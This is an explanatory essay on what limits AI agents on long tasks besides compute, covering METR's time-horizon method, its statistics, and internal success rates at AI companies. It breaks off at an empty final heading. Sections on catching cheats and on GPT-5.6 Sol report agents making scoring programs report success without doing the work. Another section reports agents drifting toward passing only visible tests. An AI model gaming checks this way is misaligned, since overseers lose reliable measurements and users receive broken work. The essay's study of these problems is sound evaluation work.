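# What limits AI systems on long tasks besides the cost of compute

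## What counts as a long task, and what counts as a limit other than compute

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or someone stops it. Agents now finish some work that would take a skilled person days or weeks. They also fail at many long tasks, and some of those failures remain even with no limit on computing power. Explaining these failures requires defining "long" and "compute", because people use both words in several senses.

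A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token takes computation, so researchers usually count tokens to measure run-time compute, the computing power a finished model uses on a task. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. An agent's instructions, commands and results accumulate in that window, and on a long task they no longer fit.

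The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists its jobs as running the loop, executing the tools, storing and retrieving notes, retrying after failures and managing any helper agents. When the record grows too long, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

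Developers train models on large amounts of text and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the choices that led to a correct answer more likely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, notes that any task a program can grade can also become training material. Scores on automatically graded tests may therefore overstate the models' abilities somewhat, which affects all the measurements below.

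### Three kinds of length

Rebuilding a large program without its source code is a good example of a long task. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR, consists of 25 such tasks. The agent may run the original program and read its documentation, and must write new code that produces exactly the same output, including on tests it never sees. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

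The job is weeks long if measured in human time and 14 hours long if measured in the agent's. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the human figure is between 6 and 50 times the agent's. Agents can also run for much longer than 14 hours. Epoch AI let one run, on a larger program, continue for 19 days at a cost of $2,600.

METR's best-known figure, the time horizon, measures task length by the time a human expert needs. It is the length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time (or at some other stated rate). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common reading that it is the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds, and they need to look up less.

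The remaining way to measure length is by the number of steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and they treat this as a property of the task, whoever attempts it. In practice, the count depends heavily on the agent and its scaffold. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, consists of 108 everyday and professional computer tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (single requests to click, type or run something), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 150. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 made about 190 calls per task when the scaffold allowed one call per step. When it could bundle several calls into a step, it made about 480 calls in 103 steps. Bundling therefore cut the number of steps by nearly half but more than doubled the number of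 calls.

Some researchers measure task length by something other than time or steps. *SkillHorizon* (2026) sorts its tasks by the number of tokens in a reference workload, from 64,000 to a million.

The choice of measure matters because different causes of failure depend on different kinds of length. A context window fills up with tokens, regardless of how long the task would take a person. If each step carries a small chance of error, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. Human time predicts both problems less precisely, but it is a better measure of how much work the agent would replace.

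### Work that cannot be split

A task made up of many short, independent pieces does not count as long, however many hours the pieces add up to. METR gives the example of a thousand separate math problems that take an hour each. This is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could finish it in an hour by working in parallel. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts can be divided up in the same way. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed. That work can't be divided among people at the start, because nobody knows what the later faults are until the earlier ones are fixed.

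*OSWorld 2.0* used a similar rule to choose tasks. The difficulty had to come from steps that depend on one another, not from repetition or chains of unrelated chores. In one task, an expense claim, the agent has to match receipts against bank records, find a personal detail in an earlier report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives halfway through.

Most large projects probably fall in between. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann spent three months using agents to rebuild the source code of a 2009 shooter game. Heumann split the work by source file, and by September 30, 2026 had 17 agents working in parallel, so much of the job was more wide than long. But the pieces also had to fit together, and some of the errors in the first month's code were in function signatures and data layouts, where one part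 of a program relies on another. Splitting a project shortens the work on each piece, but making the pieces fit together remains a separate task.

### The fixed-model test

Researchers can test whether compute limits an agent by keeping the model fixed and giving it more tokens, hours, or steps at run time. If a failure goes away, run-time compute was the limit, but if it persists however far the budget rises, the limit is something else.

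McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test on a large scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, gave up to 12 models budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. The gain from a larger budget varied widely between benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs.

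The results suggest that compute limits the mathematics, but they give less support than they seem to for the claim that something else limits the repairs. The software budget did not quite double, while the mathematics budget grew tenfold, so the flat software results might still rise with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues add that a plateau can come from the set-up of the test, such as a cap on steps, a time limit or poor handling of the context window. A better scaffold might then remove the plateau with the same model and budget. Because a scaffold is not compute, this kind of failure still belongs among the other limits, but we can learn little about the model from it.

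An agent may also leave its budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the question. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available for model calls, and one agent declared its project finished seven hours early. A larger budget would not have helped these runs. Failing to turn an available budget into progress is a fairly common limit other than compute.

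*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) ran a more direct version of the test, asking agents to turn what a model can do into a program that does the same job with little compute. Many agents hit the cap of 5 million tokens, and some of these improved substantially when rerun without it. For most agents, though, the program still fell short of the model it was meant to replace, for reasons unrelated to the token budget.

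Looser comparisons can mislead. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and that runs with more tokens did not succeed more often. These findings help with estimating costs, but they don't show that extra budget is useless, since an agent that is stuck also uses tokens.

Comparing results from two benchmarks is riskier still. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs from the executable and its documentation, and in May 2026 none of the models had fully rebuilt any of them. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.7, cost an average of $3.81 per program. A month later the same model fully solved 56 percent of the MirrorCode tasks, according to The Decoder, and its run on gotree alone had cost $251. Compute may explain the gap, but the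 1,000-step cap on ProgramBench rarely ended the model's work, since it stopped after 93 calls on average. The programs also differed, and on MirrorCode Epoch AI gives its agents a tool that runs part of the tests and reports the result, whereas the ProgramBench agents never saw a test. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

### Run-time compute and training compute

The test holds the model fixed, so it cannot show what a different model would do. Developers also use compute for training, and more or better training may remove a limit that no amount of run-time compute could.

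On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models McFadyen and colleagues tested leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept gaining as the budget grew. On all six benchmarks where they could make the comparison, newer models solved tasks that older ones did not. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any run-time budget. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much at run time to make up for it, and needs even more on harder and longer tasks, where larger models get more out of each token. Because run-time gains also level off, a developer cannot keep substituting run-time compute for training compute indefinitely.

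A limit can disappear between one model and the next. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window. Buying more tokens would not have fixed this. Anthropic's engineers changed the scaffold to clear the window and start afresh. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, it no longer stopped early, and the fix was unnecessary.

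### Where the rebuilding job can go wrong

For an agent rebuilding a large program with plenty of money and time, the most obvious danger is a wrong step. Early on, it might misread how the original program stores its data, then build forty commands on that misreading. If a test fails soon afterwards, a larger budget helps, because the agent can go back and try again. If the agent discovers the mistake only after weeks, repairing the work can take more effort than the work was worth. Heumann's agents spent their first month writing code that was pleasant to read but wrong, with some logic invented and some left out. Trying to salvage it took longer than starting over would have.

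The agent can also lose a requirement. For example, it may read in the documentation on the first day how a rarely used command treats dates, then lose that rule when the scaffold compresses the day into a paragraph. Anthropic's engineers point out that it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the one they failed was an edge case in a niche command for date annotations. We can't tell from the score whether the agents lost that rule or never worked it out. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reported in November on a test by Alibaba researchers and Asian universities in which agents had to change existing software and fell much further short. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 69.9 percent of the requirements on average, but met all of them in only 26.4 percent of the 273 tasks.

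A change of goal is harder to notice because the agent keeps working. It starts out trying to match the original program on every input, and some days later it is trying only to pass the tests it can see. A larger budget then produces more work toward the wrong goal. Heumann's agents also tended to drift, and the remedy was a timer that made them reread their instructions every hour.

Last, the agent can make a bad design choice that no test reveals. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to put a whole program into a single file with long functions, quite unlike the human-written originals. A program built like that can pass every test of its output but be hard to change later. One of Heumann's agents replaced a simple lookup of settings with one that took orders of magnitude more computation. The agent assigned to review the code let such changes through because it had no objective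 standard to apply and was swayed by the comments in which the other agents justified their work. Heumann solved the problem with a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original game, byte by byte. A team designing a new program has no original to compare against, and a larger token budget wouldn't provide one.

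## How the time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon summarizes an agent's results on a couple of hundred tasks as a single length of human work. A run that fails because the agent misread something early counts the same as one that fails because it lost track of a requirement, so the number measures how far an agent gets but gives very little information about what stopped it. METR does check whether each model had enough tokens for the tasks, so a low horizon should not just reflect a small token budget.

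METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.). The tasks have changed since then, but the procedure is much the same.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

Each task consists of instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97, from HCAST, are software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take a person from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are research engineering problems that take eight hours each.

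A typical one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A typical task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Tasks of a few seconds are needed to extend the trend back to 2019, because the old models GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything longer than a minute.

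METR groups very similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one, into families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR then pays skilled people, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks. They work in the same environment as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other participants' times. They have no background in the specific project, so their times resemble a new hire's. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

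A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow participant less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. Participants in RE-Bench were trying for the best score rather than a quick finish, so METR set the length of those tasks at eight hours and used the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

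The calculation of task length leaves out failed human attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Someone who gives up after ten hours has still provided evidence that the task is long, so leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) and found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. When METR has no usable human time for a task, it uses an estimate from an expert or researcher.

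### Running the agents and catching cheats

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then launches six independent runs on each task in the main suite, each with a limit on tokens and time. (The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task.) The whole batch of roughly a thousand runs should take a day, but in practice it takes a week or two because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair.

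METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human level. An agent that completes nine-tenths of an eight-hour job gets the same result as one that does nothing.

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by finding a way to make the scoring program report success. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and its own reading, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. This review used to be a fairly minor part of the process, but it can now change the measured time horizon by more than a factor of 20.

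### Fitting the curve

With the human times and the passes and failures in hand, METR fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. For longer tasks, the input to σ is negative and the chance is below 50%. The fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

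The slope shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and we can recover it from any two published horizons. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post that relays METR's results. The calculation goes as follows:

- For a success rate of 80 percent, the expression inside σ has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.386.
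- The gap between the two horizons is log₂(137/25), or 2.45 doublings.
- β is therefore 1.386/2.45, or about 0.56.

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.02, and σ(−1.02) is about 0.26, so GPT-5 should complete about 26 percent of eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so performance declines gradually, with no sudden cutoff at a particular length.

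The curve describes an average over many tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can be far from it. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent and the fitted probabilities were correct.

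If each attempt at a task near the horizon had a 50% chance of success, an agent with a large compute budget and a way to recognize success could eventually solve every such task by retrying. But retrying would have helped GPT-5 with only about a third of the tasks. It failed another third in all six attempts, and paying for six more seems unlikely to be worthwhile.

### Two task suites and a very wide interval

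The 2025 paper covered 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. On average, the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than the horizon of any single model. Tasks that take humans the same time differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise every model's estimate but have little effect on the trend.

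In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the rest had estimated times.

Changing the task suite shifted some models' measured horizons considerably, even though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which made less difference. On the old tasks, that switch alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270.

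Because recent models went up and old ones went down, the trend became steeper. The doubling time also depends heavily on which models one includes:

| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(In the top row, the three oldest models keep their 2025 estimates in both columns.) A doubling time of 197 days means about 3.6-fold growth a year, and one of 89 days means about 17-fold. "The METR trend" could refer to either rate unless a starting year is given.

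METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR computes these intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. To estimate precisely where a model's success rate falls to 50%, the suite has to contain both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and no task was longer than 30 hours, so the data did little to constrain the upper end of the interval.

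The 12-hour figure is a corrected estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until March 3, the fitting program included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

The same analysis tried other changes on Opus 4.6, and some of the results are odd. If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than what it did, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon drops and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

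Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of RE-Bench problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them, so the scores are probably real. But the estimate is imprecise, because it depends so heavily on a few problems.

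Errors in the human times also affect the measured horizon. METR found that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, though METR could not rule out a much smaller or larger effect.

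All of these figures lie within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quoting the 12 hours without that interval is a mistake. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol problem

The measured 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the runs in which it cheated.

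The measured success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent makes six runs at a task. In two it does the work and passes, in two it does the work badly and fails, and in two it cheats. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of two in six, or 33 percent. Discarding them gives two in four, or 50 percent, and counting them as passes gives four in six, or 67 percent. Counting cheating as failure never gives a higher rate than discarding those runs, and discarding them never gives a higher rate than counting them as passes.

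Because the slope is shallow, a difference in success rate produces a larger difference in the estimated time horizon. With GPT-5's slope of 0.56, a rise in success rate from 33 to 67 percent on tasks of a given length corresponds to a horizon 5.5 times as long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest horizon estimate is about 25 times the lowest.

Counting a run as a failure when the agent cheats makes sense because a customer who wanted a working program does not have one. But it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to do the job honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Throwing out these runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, which seems optimistic, since agents presumably cheat more often when they are stuck. Counting them as passes measures how well an agent can satisfy a checking program, which is worth knowing for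 other reasons.

The lowest figure seems the most useful for judging how much work an agent can take over. It is also the only one of the three below the 16-hour level in METR's warning. The other two are far longer than the longest task in the January suite, which takes 30 hours, so they depend on extrapolating a curve beyond the data.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes some tasks that call for judgment, which a later section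 covers.

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Both figures are from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If the trend held for another year, the horizon would grow from one work week to about ten.

Most of the difference between the doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) and the seven months in the 2025 paper comes from the choice of starting date. The 2025 suite gave almost the same result, 110 days, for models released since 2024, and the January suite gave a somewhat faster 89 days. The suites differ, so small gaps between these numbers mean little. The safest reading is that the fast pace of the last few years has continued.

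The work-week figure deserves more caution than the doubling time. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and nobody has a good record of estimating such times. (The top of Epoch AI's range for gotree was more than eight times the bottom.) If the errors were independent, many would cancel out. But if the estimators share a bias, such as a tendency to assume a slow worker, every long task and every horizon will look longer than it is.

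ErnestScribbler estimated from METR's earlier data that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

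But the error may vary with task length. For instance, METR might have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and flatten the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and asked METR for more. A suite that uses mostly measured times for short tasks and mostly estimated times for long ones has a similar weakness. If the estimates run high, part of the apparent growth comes from the switch from measured to estimated times.

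### Why METR doesn't just time more people

The cost of the obvious remedy, paying people to do the long tasks, grows in proportion to the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task, which comes to 160 hours of skilled work for a 40-hour task. Thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total for the 2025 paper. If people succeed about half the time, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, each task would have only about two usable completion times.

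A year later, with a horizon ten times longer, the thirty tasks would each have to be ten weeks long. Timing them would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work for one person. It would also take at least ten calendar weeks, however many people METR hired, because by definition no one can split these tasks up. At the current pace, the horizon would grow by more than half in that time, so the suite would be somewhat out of date by the time it was finished.

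It is also hard to get people to try their best on long tasks. METR has played down its figures on how often people succeed, saying that participants had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using those figures anyway. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring an agent to succeed half the time at every length may hold it to a standard that people don't meet. The paper proposes comparing the agent's success rate with the human one at each length. On that measure, it estimates that agents will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 to 2027, with a lot of uncertainty.

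If half of a group of professionals can't complete a task, an agent that completes it 45 percent of the time is doing about as well as they are. But this comparison relies on data on human failures, which METR trusts least. A participant who quits after six hours because the bonus isn't worth it looks the same in the data as one who couldn't do the task. Counting those who quit as failures makes AI look better than it is.

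### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These steps would be equal amounts of progress if each tenfold increase in human time made a task harder for AI by the same amount, which the formula assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the models' successes and failures, and let the relation between human time and difficulty take any shape in which longer tasks are never easier on average. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks take a person 15 times as long as two-minute tasks, but are about equally hard for AI models on average.

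A model that gets slightly better can therefore jump from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple further up the scale takes a much larger gain in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did, on all 12 of the scores they used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now only of historical interest.

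The other result is more reassuring for METR. The method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. When these scores are rescaled and plotted against release dates, they almost match METR's published chart. So the chart seems to show well how AI ability has grown, even though the minutes and hours on its axis are less reliable than they look.

Nobody knows whether this holds for the much longer tasks that now matter. The data Nguyen and Fithian used stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond that. There could be another flat stretch, where month-long tasks are about as hard for AI models as week-long ones. A modest improvement would then make the horizon jump from a week to a month. If the line gets steeper instead, the horizon could seem to stall even though the models kept improving at the same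 rate.

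## How measured horizons compare with real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a scoring program, but tasks at work often have neither. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and Google published agents' success rates on tasks from their own researchers. Both companies' rates are far below what METR's horizons would suggest.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

In October, agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November 18.

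OpenAI explained the basic method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026). A classifier, itself an AI agent, judges whether the researchers' coding agents succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. If 20 out of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and the agent succeeds at 37 of the other 80, the published rate would be 46 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. The uncertain tasks probably include much of the work that calls for judgment, so the true rate is more likely to be below the published one.

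The September report counted tasks as successful even if a human had intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures cover only tasks that agents completed on their own.

Researchers also choose what to delegate. They probably keep some work they expect an agent to fail at, which raises the success rate, and they hand over harder work as models improve, which lowers it. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

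Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building training and evaluation environments. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure between August and October. If coding tasks also tend to be longer than monitoring tasks, length explains part of the spread, but a single horizon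 for all research at OpenAI would still obscure large differences.

A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain most of the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

Despite the failures, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal survey described by Infobae preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. But some are hard to spot, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

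### Ramez Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the longest real tasks agents can complete with an 80 percent success rate take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the tools agents use.

The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

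Naam compares these minutes with what benchmarks would predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a general ability score, and among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five extra points. Extrapolating from the index gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI, or about 8.8 hours, and 41 times as long as the one at Google, or about 6.2 hours. The fast scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for mechanical scoring, which favors clearly defined tasks.

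Since the predictions are extrapolations, the true benchmark horizons could be shorter. In Naam's own chart, the measured 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, is 4 hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure. But 8.8 hours is plausible for a newer model. METR's 50% horizon for recent models is about a work week, or 40 hours, and GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon for recent models would be about 7 hours.

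OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check on the 16 minutes. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges of task length are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's curve through the success rates at those two lengths gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
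| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since that figure includes an adjustment that this one doesn't. The curve is also fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's figure is about right for OpenAI's data.

Naam claims that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, and points to slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changes in seven months, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would give almost fourfold growth over the same period. So the gap does seem to be widening, but much more slowly at 50% than at 80%.

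Ambiguous requests might explain some of the gap. A request that nobody could satisfy fails however long the work appears to take. If a fifth of all requests were like that, an agent that did everything else perfectly would only just reach 80 percent, and any real agent would fall below that at every task length. Excluding those requests, by dividing OpenAI's October rates by 0.8, raises the rates to 57.5 and 44 percent and the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The predicted 8.8 hours is still 12 times as long. One request in five seems like a high estimate, so ambiguity probably can't account for most of the gap.

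### Whose hours?

METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who already knows it can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. For example, a bug might take a newcomer ten hours to fix, including nine spent learning how the program works, but take the program's regular developer only one. METR would credit an agent that fixed the bug with a ten-hour task. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, OpenAI would credit the same agent with a one-hour task.

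Some of the gap may therefore come from a difference in units. At a 50 percent success rate, METR's work week of about 40 hours is 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's figures. A full tenfold correction would reduce that ratio to about 2. It would also reduce Naam's ratios for an 80 percent success rate from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

The smaller numbers are close to what Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put horizons on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies at a half or a third of those on METR's suite, and saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly. (For software tasks that are easy to verify, Greenblatt thought the horizon was about 20 times longer than METR's.)

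Greenblatt and Naam could therefore both be roughly right if insiders are ten times faster on these tasks, but ten is the top of the range. If insiders are only three times faster, the gap at 50 percent is about 6 times, and it has probably grown since April. Timing OpenAI researchers and outside contractors on the same few dozen tasks would help a lot in settling the question.

A company deciding whether an agent can take over an experienced employee's work cares about that employee's hours, and a METR horizon of 40 hours might equal only four of them. Changing the units doesn't make the agents more useful to OpenAI. An agent may also fail at an internal task because it lacks the employee's background knowledge. That is a real failure, and more tokens will fix it only if someone has written the knowledge down where the agent can find it.

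### Objections to METR's tasks and human times

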